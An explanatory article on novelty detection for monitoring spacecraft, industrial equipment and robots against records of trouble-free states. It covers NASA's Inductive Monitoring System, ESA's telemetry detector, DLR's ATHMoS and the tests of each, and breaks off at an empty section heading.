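# Novelty detection against a compact record of a system's own trouble-free states

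## What this kind of monitor does

A novelty monitor is a program that runs alongside another system, such as a satellite, an industrial plant, a mail server or a robot, and raises an alarm when that system enters a state unlike those in its trouble-free past. Engineers build the monitor from incident-free states, which the system passed through in testing or earlier service with no recorded failure or accident. They condense these states into a record of normal operation, and the monitor compares each new state with it. A state that resembles nothing in the record is a novelty, which may be the first sign of a fault or may be harmless.

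An incident-free history doesn't prove that a system is safe. A pipe may have carried too much pressure for a year and not burst yet.

Machine-learning researchers call the general task novelty detection. *A review of novelty detection* also calls it "one-class classification", because the model describes only normal data and treats whatever fits badly as foreign. Researchers in several fields developed the idea during the 1990s. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) fitted a statistical model to "normal" system states and used it to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) proposed checking the inputs of neural networks in industrial use for novelty, since inputs that differ greatly from the training data are an important source of errors.

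In computer security, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) a program makes in normal use, and treated unfamiliar sequences as possible signs of an intrusion (*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, 1996). Rushby suggested using this technique in safety-critical software (*Runtime Certification*, 2008). Engineers at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) have applied the same idea to telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground. Robotics researchers now use it on robots that learn their behaviour from demonstrations.

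### The monitoring loop

The first step in building such a monitor is to choose what to measure. Iverson, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations*, give an example with three pressures, two valve positions and two temperatures. At one moment the seven instruments read 2857.2, 86.4%, 1218.4, 96.2%, 1104.1, 49.8 and 37.6. This list is a state vector, which describes the system at one moment or over one short period. It is a point in seven-dimensional space, and the method assumes that faulty states lie far from the points that normal operation produces.

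The monitor cannot react to anything that the vector leaves out, so people who know the system are needed to choose the entries. Flight controllers often suggest extra ones, such as the rate at which a pressure changes or the difference between a valve's commanded and actual positions. Adding readings from the preceding moments lets the vector capture short trends. A vector can also summarize a longer period. For example, *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014), from ESA, reduces 48 hours of a single measurement (one orbit of the XMM-Newton satellite) to its average, standard deviation, maximum and minimum.

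Raw numbers make poor vectors. With one pressure near 2,900 and one temperature near 40, a trivial wobble in the pressure would swamp a serious change in the temperature. Engineers therefore rescale each entry, typically to

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the reading, μ the average of that measurement and σ its standard deviation, or typical spread. They can then multiply an entry by a weight. Iverson and colleagues suggest a high weight for a pressure that the system must hold exactly, and a low one for something like the outside temperature, whose changes rarely matter.

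Next the engineers collect vectors from incident-free operation and condense them. The summary may consist of boxes around past readings, as in NASA's Inductive Monitoring System, or of stored examples, event sequences, a catalogue of situations, or a neural network that has learned to recognise normal data. In service the monitor gives each new vector a novelty score, a number for how far it lies from the record. If the record R is simply a set of stored vectors r, the score can be the ordinary straight-line distance to the nearest one:

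score(x) = the smallest value, over all r in R, of √[(x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + … + (xₙ − rₙ)²].

A state identical to a stored one scores zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, and choosing that threshold is a separate problem. Some designs raise an alarm only after more than one high score. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, add up the scores over a short sliding window, because the robots they study can often get through a brief unfamiliar moment but tend to fail after several in a row.

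The response to an alarm depends mostly on how much time there is. ESA's detector sends flight control engineers a list of the measurements that behaved in a new way, and the engineers decide what to do. A robot arm about to drop something leaves no time for that, so its alarm may have to trigger a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour such as stopping. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) places this decision in the deployment stage, where developers define the immediate action, how to assess an alert's impact and how to correct the problem. If people investigate a novelty and judge it normal, they can add it to the record so that the monitor accepts it next time.

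### Why the record holds only normal data

This kind of monitor learns only from trouble-free states. A supervised monitor also learns from failures, using examples that people have labelled "normal" or "faulty". Martínez Heras and Donati grant that the supervised approach works quite well for known types of fault, but they object that the faults that disturb a mission most are generally those that happen for the first time, so there are no earlier examples to learn from.

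An unsupervised program needs no labelled data. It flags whatever is rare as suspect, so it treats a fault that has recurred often enough as normal.

ESA's detector learns only from nominal examples, which show behaviour that engineers accept as normal. Martínez Heras and Donati call this semisupervised learning. Nobody has to guess in advance what a fault will look like, and a fault does not become part of the record by recurring. However, somebody must vouch for the data, because a fault that nobody noticed during the nominal period enters the record as normal.

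The case is even stronger for robots. Römer and colleagues point out that staging failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that a robot in a complex setting can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect labelled examples. They build and calibrate their monitor on a few successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also uses a small set of successful runs from validation to characterise nominal behaviour and calibrate the failure detector.

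Rushby has a different reason, specific to software, for basing the model of normal behaviour on observed runs rather than on analysis of the program's code. A model derived from the code suits computer security, where a virus alters a program whose original code was sound. In a safety problem, the code has not changed and already contains the mistake. A model derived from that code treats the mistake as normal, so the monitor raises no alarm when it takes effect. Rushby argues that test runs are less likely to contain faulty behaviour, because engineers who see a fault in testing fix it. This argument depends on very thorough testing, of the kind that flight software receives.

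### New does not mean faulty

Martínez Heras and Donati set out to detect anomalies automatically and concluded that they could not, which is why the method is called "novelty detection". ESA's *Novelty Detection*, a short public description of the project, states the most that the detector can establish: "What is happening today in parameter P never happened before". Either something is going wrong, or the spacecraft is behaving normally in a new way. Unusually high radiation can produce such a reading, and so can a planned manoeuvre like entering orbit around Venus.

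Rushby describes the same ambiguity in software, where a departure from the behaviour seen in tests may be an error or a scenario that nobody tested. If an untested scenario is more likely, Rushby recommends logging the event without intervening in the program. The log then shows where testing was incomplete.

A learning robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions, can often cope with scenes that are out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from conditions other than those that produced its training data. A monitor that detects only novelty will therefore interrupt the robot unnecessarily. Römer and colleagues add a second test. Their system samples many possible next actions from the policy and estimates their entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is low when the actions fall into a few clear alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and high when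 they form no clear pattern. The distance between the actions would be a poor guide, because a robot that is about to succeed may have several very different good options. The system raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the entropy is high. Across five simulated and real environments, this combination separated real failures from harmless novelty better than earlier methods did. The improvement comes from evidence about the policy's own uncertainty, which no record of past scenes contains.

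The monitor can also make the opposite error and accept a familiar state that ends badly. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the developers designed the car for. A rare European sign is within them, but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that appears in many images, because of how the developers trained the network. A monitor that holds a record of the training images should flag the Chinese sign and may flag the rare one. It would accept the third, because the sign is familiar and the weakness is in the network.

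### Fixed limits and written specifications

The usual alarm in spacecraft operations is much simpler. Engineers set an upper and a lower limit for a measurement, and an alarm sounds when a reading crosses either one. Martínez Heras and Donati consider these limits useful but list several weaknesses. Engineers set them only for some measurements and must revise them as the spacecraft ages. Some alarms are predictable, such as those that sound because one receiver setting goes outside its limits every time a ground station picks up or loses the signal. A fault can also develop without any reading crossing a limit.

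Martínez Heras and Donati give the example of a thermostat on XMM-Newton that had behaved the same way for ten years. In mid-May 2009 its upper switching temperature began to fall. The temperature later oscillated in a narrow band, further inside the limits than the healthy cycle had been, and then dropped to almost 22 degrees without raising an alarm. It crossed the lower limit on 13 July, at 21.25 degrees. Martínez Heras and Donati gave their detector the data from January to March as nominal and replayed April to July, and it flagged the change two months before the limit alarm. They already knew about the fault, so the test shows that the data contained signs of it. The test is weaker evidence about false alarms, which are alarms on states that turn out to be normal. Users reported very few of them, but the article gives no rate.

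Runtime verification is another established way to check a running system. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. Someone writes the property, usually in a formal logic, and a tool turns it into a monitor. Rushby gives the example "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour" after recounting a 2005 fuel emergency on an Airbus A340, in which two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel. If an hour passes with no pumping, the system has broken the rule, whether or not such a gap is unusual.

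A novelty monitor works without a rule or model that defines correct behaviour. Forrest and colleagues considered this an advantage over earlier security work, in which researchers formally specified the operations each program was allowed to perform. Forrest's group could build their description of a program just by tracing its normal runs, but their method could not give a definite verdict on whether the program had misbehaved.

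Written rules cover only what somebody thought to write and what the system can check. Near Perth in 2005, a Boeing 777's air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs. Rushby judges that no monitor could have checked the restart procedure's assumption directly, because a system cannot always tell which of its components are faulty. Rushby proposes checking instead that the system behaves "as usual", but does not show that this would have caught the problem in this case.

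*Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) describes a "dependability cage" for autonomous systems that runs two monitors side by side. One compares the system's behaviour with its requirements, and the other checks whether the current situation is known from development.

### How fine the record should be

In any compact record, some different states have to count as the same. The record's coarseness is how much two states can differ and still count as the same, and it largely determines which mistakes the monitor makes.

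Suppose engineers test a pump at two settings. At idle it reads 20 bar and 40 °C, and at full load it reads 80 bar and 70 °C. A monitor with a very fine record accepts only these exact pairs, so it raises a false alarm when the pump idles at 20.4 bar and 41 °C on a warm morning. A very coarse record keeps only the lowest and highest value of each measurement, 20 to 80 bar and 40 to 70 °C, which makes it no better than a set of fixed limits. A monitor with this record accepts the warm-morning reading, but it also accepts 22 bar at 69 °C, where the pump runs hot while delivering very little pressure. The engineers never tested that state, so accepting it as familiar is a missed novelty.

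A record in between might allow 5 bar and 3 degrees either side of each tested pair. It accepts the warm morning and rejects the hot pump. It also rejects 50 bar at 55 °C, which is probably just the pump at half load. The engineers could widen the margins until that state fits, but this would also let in other untested states. They would do better to run the pump at half load and add the result to the record.

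*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) draws much the same distinctions for a monitor that puts boxes around the internal values of a neural network. If a false alarm falls just outside a box, the record is too precise and the box should grow. A false alarm far outside every box indicates that the training data were insufficient. If the monitor accepts an input that the network gets wrong, the record is too coarse, and the paper's remedy is to split the data into clusters and put a smaller box around each.

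More data reduces false alarms, but adding to the record can only enlarge what the monitor accepts. Forrest and colleagues describe the extreme case for their method, which checks short sequences of system calls, for example six calls long. If normal use produced every possible sequence of that length, the monitor could never detect anything.

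## Boxes drawn around past sensor readings

David Iverson developed the Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) at NASA's Ames Research Center and published the method in 2004. IMS draws boxes around groups of similar past readings and treats a new reading as familiar if it falls inside any of them. Before training starts, engineers can choose how coarse this record will be.

A box lists a lowest and highest value for each entry in the state vector. *Inductive System Health Monitoring* (Iverson, 2004) gives a sample box for the earlier example of seven instruments. The first pressure may be between 2,855.8 and 2,857.6, the first valve may be 86.2% to 86.8% open, and the other five measurements have similarly narrow ranges. These ranges apply only in combination, which separate limits on each measurement cannot express. A valve position of 86.5% is normal if the other six measurements are also within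 their ranges, and another box may pair a very different valve position with different pressures.

### How the program builds its boxes

Training starts with an empty record. The program rescales the first state vector and draws a small box around it. Each later vector then goes through the same steps:

1. The program finds the box whose centre is nearest to the new vector.
2. If the distance to that centre is less than a set value, the maximum cluster radius, the vector joins the box. Wherever the vector sticks out, the program moves the box's limits outward to take it in, with a small margin.
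3. If the distance is greater, the program draws a new box around the vector.

The radius has the most influence on the result. Excluding the margins, no side of a box can grow longer than twice the radius, because a vector joins only if it lies within one radius of the centre. A small radius therefore produces many small boxes, which detect smaller changes but take longer to search. A large radius produces fewer, larger boxes, which suit a slow computer or noisy sensors but accept more readings as normal. Engineers can adjust the radius to match the hardware. In ground tests for the TacSat-3 satellite, Iverson and colleagues ran a record of more than 1,000 boxes using under 1% of the processor's capacity.

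The other two settings control the margins. The initial cluster size sets the width of a new box as a percentage of each value in the vector that started it, so a reading of 50 might start a range from 49.5 to 50.5. The cluster growth percent sets how far the limits move beyond a newly added reading. Iverson's patent *Inductive monitoring system constructed from nominal system data* (2008) suggests that 2% is adequate in many cases. Without such margins, small sensor errors, sensor wear and gaps in the training data would cause false alarms.

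The boxes also depend on the order of the data. Suppose a sensor reports 20, 24 and 28 degrees, the radius is 5 and the program adds no margins. The program starts a box at 20. The reading of 24 is 4 degrees from the centre, so it joins, and the box now runs from 20 to 24 with its centre at 22. The reading of 28 is 6 degrees from that centre, so it starts a second box. If the same readings arrive in reverse, the program creates one box from 24 to 28 and another at 20. A later reading of 26 is inside a box in the second record but 2 degrees outside both boxes in the first.

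Iverson and colleagues consider this dependence on order an advantage over k-means, a standard clustering method whose result does not depend on the order of the data. Readings taken close together in time tend to end up in the same box, which may help separate distinct operations. Order dependence also means that two engineers who feed in the same archive in different orders can get different monitors.

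### Scoring a new reading

During monitoring, the program measures the distance to the edge of the nearest box instead of its centre. For each measurement it works out a gap, which is how far the reading lies beyond the nearer limit, or zero if the reading is within the limits. The novelty score combines the gaps:

score = √(gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gapₙ²).

A reading anywhere inside a box scores zero. The program also reports the separate gaps. NASA's *Inductive Monitoring System (IMS)* (2010) explains that these can help isolate the cause. Users set the alarm threshold.

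Suppose a record has two boxes. Box A covers pressures of 10 to 12 bar with the valve 50% to 54% open, and box B covers 20 to 22 bar with the valve 80% to 84% open. A new reading of 11 bar and 82% would pass separate limits on pressure and valve position, which would run from 10 to 22 bar and from 50% to 84%. But the valve is 28 points above box A's upper limit, and the pressure is 9 bar below box B's lower limit. Box B is nearer, so the score is 9, all of it from the pressure.

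That answer depends on the units. In kilopascals, the pressure gap to box B is 900, so box A becomes the nearest. Engineers can avoid this by dividing each gap by the measurement's range in the training data, here 12 bar and 34 percentage points. The last row of the table also gives pressure a weight of two.

| Treatment of the two measurements | Distance to box A | Distance to box B | Deviation reported in |
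|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, pressure in bar | 28 | 9 | pressure |
| Raw, pressure in kilopascals | 28 | 900 | valve position |
| Divided by range | 0.82 | 0.75 | pressure |
| Divided by range, pressure counted double | 0.82 | 1.50 | valve position |

All four versions give a score above zero, but they differ in which measurement they flag. Doubling the weight of the pressure moves the reported deviation to the valve, because box A is now closer than box B. The reported shares are therefore a hint about where to look, but on their own they don't show whether the valve is too far open for the pressure or the pressure is too low for the valve.

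After rescaling, an on/off measurement changes by 100% of its range whenever the switch flips, which would outweigh changes in the other measurements. Spirkovska, Iverson and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection for Next-Generation Space Launch Ground Operations*, recommend leaving such measurements out or giving them a weight of about 1/10,000. At that weight, a flipped switch counts as much as a change of 0.01% of the range in an ordinary measurement, so the monitor would barely react to a switch in the wrong position.

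If a measurement drops out during operation, the program can ignore its limits in every box and use the rest. Iverson and colleagues found that this worked about as well as training a new record without the missing measurement, and took a fraction of the work. It should not add false alarms, but it can hide a fault. If the valve sensor fails in the example, box A keeps only the limits "10 to 12 bar", and the reading of 11 bar scores zero.

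Checking thousands of boxes takes time, so the program described in the patent sorts them by their distance from a fixed reference point. Suppose a new reading lies 50 units from that point and the program has already found a box 3 units from the reading. Any closer box must contain points between 47 and 53 units from the reference point, so the program can skip boxes that lie wholly outside that range.

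### Choosing the measurements

The patent describes a vector for the oxygen supply to an experimental rocket motor at Ames, where a fault would typically show up as the wrong flow for the current pressures and valve settings. The vector has seven entries. Four are direct readings of two valve positions, the pressure in the oxygen tank and the pressure just before the orifice that feeds the combustion chamber. The fifth is the difference between the two pressures, which lets the program recognise similar behaviour at different absolute pressures. The last two are the change in each pressure since the previous sample.

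A monitor for the engines of a Black Hawk research helicopter includes earlier samples instead. Its 15-entry vector holds five measurements, including torque, fuel flow and rotor speed, at three consecutive moments.

Spirkovska and colleagues recommend using the smallest set of related measurements that is enough to monitor the system well, and advise against including everything the system records. A smaller set is also more likely to work as well on new data as on the training data.

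### A separate record for each operating mode

A reading that is normal in one phase of operation can be a serious fault in another. Spirkovska and colleagues give the example of aircraft oil pressure, which may be low for a few seconds after the engine starts but should not be low in flight. If all the training data go into one record, the boxes from engine start still apply in flight, and a low oil pressure reading then may fall inside one of them.

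The remedy is to train a separate record for each mode and switch between them. Iverson and colleagues did this for the equipment that filled the Space Shuttle's external tank with liquid hydrogen. They gathered data from 30 earlier fuel loads, divided each load into up to eight phases, and trained a record for every phase of each subsystem, 40 in all. A supervising program identified the current phase and loaded the matching records. On the first launch attempt of the STS-134 mission, the system ran on live data through seven phases before a fault elsewhere in the Shuttle stopped the countdown ahead of the eighth. Its scores correctly showed normal operation.

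Splitting the data by mode leaves fewer examples for each record. It also makes the monitor depend on whatever identifies the mode. If the mode is misidentified, the monitor compares readings with the wrong boxes.

### Tests with real and injected faults

The best-known test concerns the Space Shuttle Columbia, which broke up during re-entry in 2003. A piece of foam insulation had damaged its left wing about 82 seconds after launch, but mission controllers saw no sign of trouble in the telemetry until re-entry, 17 days into the flight. In a 2004 analysis of the launch data, Iverson trained IMS on five earlier Columbia flights, using four temperature sensors in each wing. Because the weather differed between launches, he expressed three of the temperatures relative to the fourth. IMS produced 490 boxes for the left wing and 237 for the right. The left wing's score began to climb shortly after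 the foam strike and reached nearly five times the right wing's.

In *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics*, Iverson repeated the analysis with ten training flights and a largely different set of sensors. The records grew to 1,212 and 840 boxes, and the left wing's score rose to nearly three times the right's. The two analyses agree, which suggests that the signal did not depend on a lucky choice of sensors. But Iverson knew which wing had failed and when, and neither analysis shows how often the monitor would have raised an alarm on a healthy flight.

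Spirkovska and colleagues also tested IMS on a real hydrogen leak, which sensors detected in March 2009 while crews were fuelling the Shuttle for the STS-119 mission. They trained IMS on seven measurements from a single normal fuelling for the same mission, then replayed the leak. The score closely followed the leak detector's reading. When they removed both hydrogen detectors and a valve indicator, leaving two pressures and two temperatures, the score still rose, but later and less strongly. The pressures and temperatures therefore contained indirect evidence of the leak. The same record gave similar results for a leak on a later mission, STS-127.

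Both tests used archived data. Iverson and colleagues also report that IMS found a fault live in 2011, in a prototype space habitat that NASA had set up in the Arizona desert. Within the first day, after training on very little data, IMS detected a data network failure that the operators had missed.

Real faults are rare, so researchers also inject them. When Iverson increased the fuel-flow readings of one helicopter engine by 10% to 15%, the monitor showed a clear deviation. In a simulation of the rocket motor, a shutoff valve stuck open at 20 degrees instead of closing, and IMS detected the fault within 0.2 simulated seconds. IMS had trained on clean simulated data for that test, but such data later proved inadequate for monitoring the real motor.

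Martin, Schwabacher and Matthews report the most thorough test in *Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Performance for the Ares I-X Ground Diagnostic Prototype*. Ares I-X, an uncrewed test rocket that flew in October 2009, had no past data of its own, so they trained IMS on data from the very similar steering system of the Shuttle's boosters and inserted simulated faults into other Shuttle data. They measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen faulty moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

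The result was 0.999 at the launch pad but only 0.869 in the assembly building, mainly because a simulated fuel leak there raised the score by little more than its normal variation. Even 0.869 is probably slightly too high, because the radius, 0.13, was chosen to give the best average on these same faults.

Martin and colleagues also compared IMS with TEAMS, a commercial program in which engineers had modelled the known failures by hand. In 21 trials, IMS detected the fault before TEAMS twice, at the same time six times and later 13 times, twice by more than 200 minutes. A hand-built model therefore works better for faults that engineers can describe in advance. IMS is useful for faults that nobody described, but Martin and colleagues had no way to simulate those.

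On Ares I-X itself, the monitor flagged three periods in the assembly building that turned out not to be failures. In one of them, technicians had tested steering actuators that were detached from the rocket nozzle, so the actuators moved further than they had in the Shuttle data.

### Other ways to group the data

Orca, another program that NASA has used, scores a reading by its average distance to its nearest neighbours instead of building boxes. It can find outliers within the data set it is examining. IMS cannot find outliers in its own training data, because it draws boxes around all of that data, including errors, and so gives every training reading a score of zero. Iverson and colleagues have sometimes used Orca to remove outliers before training IMS.

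A one-class support vector machine transforms the data into a space with many more dimensions and fits a boundary there. This corresponds to a curved boundary around the original readings, which can follow the shape of the data more closely than a box can but is harder for an engineer to inspect. Iverson and colleagues report that the method often detects quite different anomalies from those found by IMS and Orca, and they recommend running several tools together.

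Haddock (2015), in *Inductive Monitoring Systems*, kept the idea of IMS but replaced its learning step with k-means to monitor CubeSats, which are small, cheap satellites. K-means starts with a fixed number of cluster centres, assigns each reading to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its readings, and repeats. Haddock used k-means++ to choose well-spread starting centres and the gap statistic to estimate how many clusters the data contain. The result no longer depends on the order of the data, and the user does not have to choose a radius. But the program needs the whole data set at once, whereas IMS can process readings as they arrive.

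Haddock's version detected every abnormal condition in a test on emulated satellite data with 56 measurements. But Haddock had introduced those conditions deliberately and did not run the original IMS on the same data, so the test does not show which way of forming clusters is better.

### Empty corners and many dimensions

A box includes combinations of readings that never occurred. Suppose that in box A the pressure and the valve position always rose together, from 10 bar at 50% to 12 bar at 54%. The readings then lie along a diagonal, but the box also covers the two empty corners. A reading of 10 bar at 54% scores zero, although the system has never been in that state. A large radius makes the problem worse because it could merge boxes A and B into one that includes the suspicious reading of 11 bar at 82%.

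Smaller boxes reduce the problem, and *Outside the Box* proposes them for a neural network's internal values. But the corners take up a larger share of a box's volume as the number of measurements grows. If normal readings form a round cloud that just touches the sides, the cloud fills 79% of a two-dimensional box, 52% of a three-dimensional one and about 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one. Nearly all of the ten-dimensional box then covers states that the system was never in, and the monitor scores them all zero.

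Having many measurements can also hide a fault that affects only one of them. If 100 rescaled measurements each lie 0.1 outside the nearest box because of ordinary noise, the score is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. If a fault then increases one of those gaps fivefold, to 0.5, the score rises only to about 1.11.

The Ares I-X tests contradict a claim by Iverson and colleagues that methods of this kind work as effectively with dozens of measurements as with a few. One simulated fault was an actuator that stuck during a positioning test. Martin and colleagues could detect it only by training IMS on a single number, the difference between the commanded and actual position. Adding any other measurement made IMS miss the fault. They concluded that IMS was the wrong tool for this fault, because using so few measurements also reduced its ability to detect unknown faults.

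## Distance from stored examples of normal periods

Some monitors keep the normal examples themselves instead of drawing boxes, and measure how isolated each new example is. The detector that Martínez Heras and Donati built for the European Space Agency works this way. It examines each telemetry measurement, or parameter, separately, and each example in its record is a whole period of that parameter's history instead of a single reading.

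### Four numbers for each period

The detector reduces a period to its average, standard deviation, maximum and minimum. The distance between two periods X and Y is then

d(X, Y) = √[(avgX − avgY)² + (stdX − stdY)² + (maxX − maxY)² + (minX − minY)²].

Suppose a thermostat normally keeps a tank between 24 and 30 °C, with an average of 27 and a standard deviation of 2. It then starts switching the heater off at 27 °C, so the average falls to 25.5, the standard deviation to 1 and the maximum to 27, while the minimum stays at 24. Every new reading is still inside the old range, so fixed limits would raise no alarm. But the distance between the two periods is √(1.5² + 1² + 3² + 0²) = 3.5.

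Martínez Heras and Donati chose these statistics partly because they still work when the sampling rate changes or few samples arrive. The statistics ignore the order of the readings, so a temperature that climbs steadily for two days gives the same four numbers as one that falls steadily over the same range.

Engineers choose the length of the period, typically one orbit or one planning cycle. It should be long enough for a behaviour to develop, but not so long that it includes many different behaviours.

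### Why density matters as well as distance

Whether 3.5 is a large distance depends on how much healthy periods differ from one another. Suppose, for simplicity, that periods are compared only by average temperature, and that eight are stored. Four from one operating mode average 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 °C, and four from another average 30, 32, 34 and 36 °C. A new period at 21.3 °C is 1 degree from its nearest neighbour, and one at 38 °C is 2 degrees from its nearest neighbour. The period at 21.3 °C is more unusual because its neighbours are only a tenth of a degree apart, but any distance threshold that flags it also flags the one at 38 °C.

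The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues published in 2000, solves this by comparing how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The user picks a number of neighbours, k. For a new point p, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Find the k stored points nearest to p. For each such neighbour o, let r(o) be the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
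2. Set reach(p, o) to d(p, o) or r(o), whichever is larger. This stops very small distances from distorting the result.
3. Compute density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the k neighbours), and compute the density of each neighbour in the same way.
4. Compute LOF(p) = (average density of the k neighbours) / density(p).

With k = 2, the period at 21.3 °C gets a factor of 7.0 and the period at 38 °C gets 1.3, so the ranking is now correct.

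A factor of 1 or less means that the point is clearly normal, but higher values have no fixed meaning. Martínez Heras and Donati point out that 1.1 may indicate an outlier in one data set, while 2 may be normal in another. They therefore use the local outlier probability (LoOP), which Kriegel and colleagues derived from LOF in 2009. It replaces the density with a typical distance to the neighbours,

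σ(p) = √(average of d(p, o)² over the k neighbours),

and compares this with the same quantity for the neighbours:

PLOF(p) = σ(p) / (average σ(o) over the k neighbours) − 1.

The last step puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

LoOP(p) = max{0, erf[PLOF(p) / (λ · s · √2)]}.

Here s is the square root of the average PLOF² across the data set, and λ sets the sensitivity, with higher values giving lower scores. The error function, erf, gives the share of a bell curve that lies within a given distance of its centre. With k = 2, λ = 2 and s calculated from the eight stored periods, the period at 21.3 °C scores almost 1 and the period at 38 °C scores 0.20.

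ESA's detector calculates this probability with k set to 10, 20 and 30 and keeps the lowest of the three values. This reduces false alarms, but the detector then accepts any period that looks ordinary at even one setting. The detector sorts the engineers' list by this probability. The formula contains no information about how often faults occur, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine out of ten such periods are faulty.

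When the stored examples are very close together, trivial changes can look novel. *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a nearest-neighbour monitor that EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite organisation, runs on the same four statistics for its Sentinel-3 satellites. In one week the monitor flagged 43 of about 100 orbits for a regulated voltage. The voltage had read one digital step lower, a quarter of a millivolt, for about 4% of each flagged orbit. When the team added a simulated week of such small variations to the record, only four of the 43 orbits remained outliers.

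### The tests on XMM-Newton

The main test of ESA's detector was the XMM-Newton thermostat fault, which the detector flagged two months before the limit alarm. The nominal data from January to March 2009, divided into 48-hour periods, gave it only about 45 examples.

Such a short record was enough because the thermostat's normal cycle hardly varied. A temperature that follows the seasons would have needed a much longer record.

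Another test was on one of the satellite's reaction wheels, which spin to turn the spacecraft. Friction in the wheel had increased, possibly because its bearing lacked lubricant. The detector took May 2005 as nominal, examined the wheel's torque in May 2010 and gave the fault a high probability. XMM-Newton's flight control team believed that with an earlier warning they could have relubricated the wheel sooner and prolonged its life. But the test compared a healthy month with a faulty one five years later, so it doesn't show how early the detector would have given a warning. The detector might also have flagged five years of ordinary wear as novel.

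After these trials, the detector checked about 2,000 XMM-Newton parameters every day. Engineers can also use it to confirm the effects of a planned manoeuvre. They use recent data as the record, and the detector lists every parameter that has changed, including those affected by unexpected side effects.

### New combinations of normal values

Because the detector checks each parameter alone, it misses new combinations of normal values. In the earlier example, a pressure of 11 bar and a valve 82% open are each normal in some operating mode, so the detector would accept both, even though they had never occurred together. Martínez Heras and Donati acknowledge that NASA's Inductive Monitoring System can catch such cases. They object that engineers must decide in advance which parameters belong together, and that this choice determines which faults the system can find.

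EUMETSAT partly gets around the limitation by counting how many parameters are outliers in the same orbit. A small piece of debris that hits a satellite may disturb many attitude-control parameters slightly and none of them dramatically. Trollope and colleagues therefore scored 13 parameters separately and looked for orbits in which at least seven were outliers, leaving out known manoeuvres. The method found all five suspected impacts the team had recorded between April 2019 and June 2024, plus nine further candidates. However, it works only if the individual parameters look unusual, so it wouldn't flag the valve and the pressure.

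Status parameters cause a different problem. If 1 means "off", 2 means "standby" and 3 means "on", a device that alternates equally between off and on has an average status of 2, or "standby". The French space agency CNES tried ESA's detector in 2013. Fuertes, Picart and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Spacecraft Health Monitoring with Automatic Anomaly Detection Techniques*, report that it found some abnormal events but could not be applied directly to status parameters. For these parameters, they calculated how often each state occurs and how likely each state is to follow another. These features are suited to detecting a fault that CNES had missed for several days, in which a jammed star tracker kept restarting and its validity flag switched repeatedly between true and false.

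### ATHMoS at the German Aerospace Center

Since 2022, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has used a more elaborate monitor, the Automated Telemetry Health Monitoring System (ATHMoS). *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on more than 1,000 parameters of the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X. ATHMoS analyses archived data once a day.

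ATHMoS divides each parameter's history into 1.5-hour windows, about the time a satellite takes to complete one low Earth orbit. A new window starts every 30 minutes, giving 48 a day and about 17,500 a year. ATHMoS converts each window into a vector of statistics. For continuous parameters, it calculates these statistics from the raw signal, a smoothed version of the signal, and the noise, which is the difference between the two.

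The training data is unlabelled, so ATHMoS first removes obvious outliers. It uses a variant of DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points ungrouped. This step cannot remove a fault that recurred often enough to form its own group.

ATHMoS then scores new windows with an algorithm called OPVID (Outlier Probability Via Intrinsic Dimension). Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby points spread out. One common estimate uses only the distances d₁ to dₖ from a point to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

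ID = −1 / (average of ln(dᵢ / dₖ)).

For a point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated intrinsic dimension is about 1.7. For an isolated point with neighbours at 101, 102, 103 and 104, it is about 69, because the distances are nearly equal relative to their size. OPVID evaluates intrinsic dimension across a point's neighbourhood and converts the result into a probability, much as LoOP does with distances.

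Schlag, O'Meara and Wickler, who developed OPVID, compared it with LOF and LoOP in *Numerical Analysis of Automated Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Satellite Telemetry*. They scattered 3,000 random points in a cube and placed one anomaly outside it. With more than 40 dimensions, LoOP gave the anomaly about the same score as the normal points. OPVID still separated them clearly at 200 dimensions. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since OPVID used a reference set of 300 neighbours for each point and the other two methods used 60.

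The choice of statistics also mattered. Schlag and colleagues tested several sets on a reaction-wheel temperature. The score passed the 90% alarm threshold during a month of normal data when they used the four statistics from ESA's detector, and also when they used a set of 33. The smaller set designed for ATHMoS gave low scores in the normal month and still detected a real anomaly. When the team added ten features from a neural network, the anomaly's score barely crossed the threshold.

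### Two models and a rule about persistence

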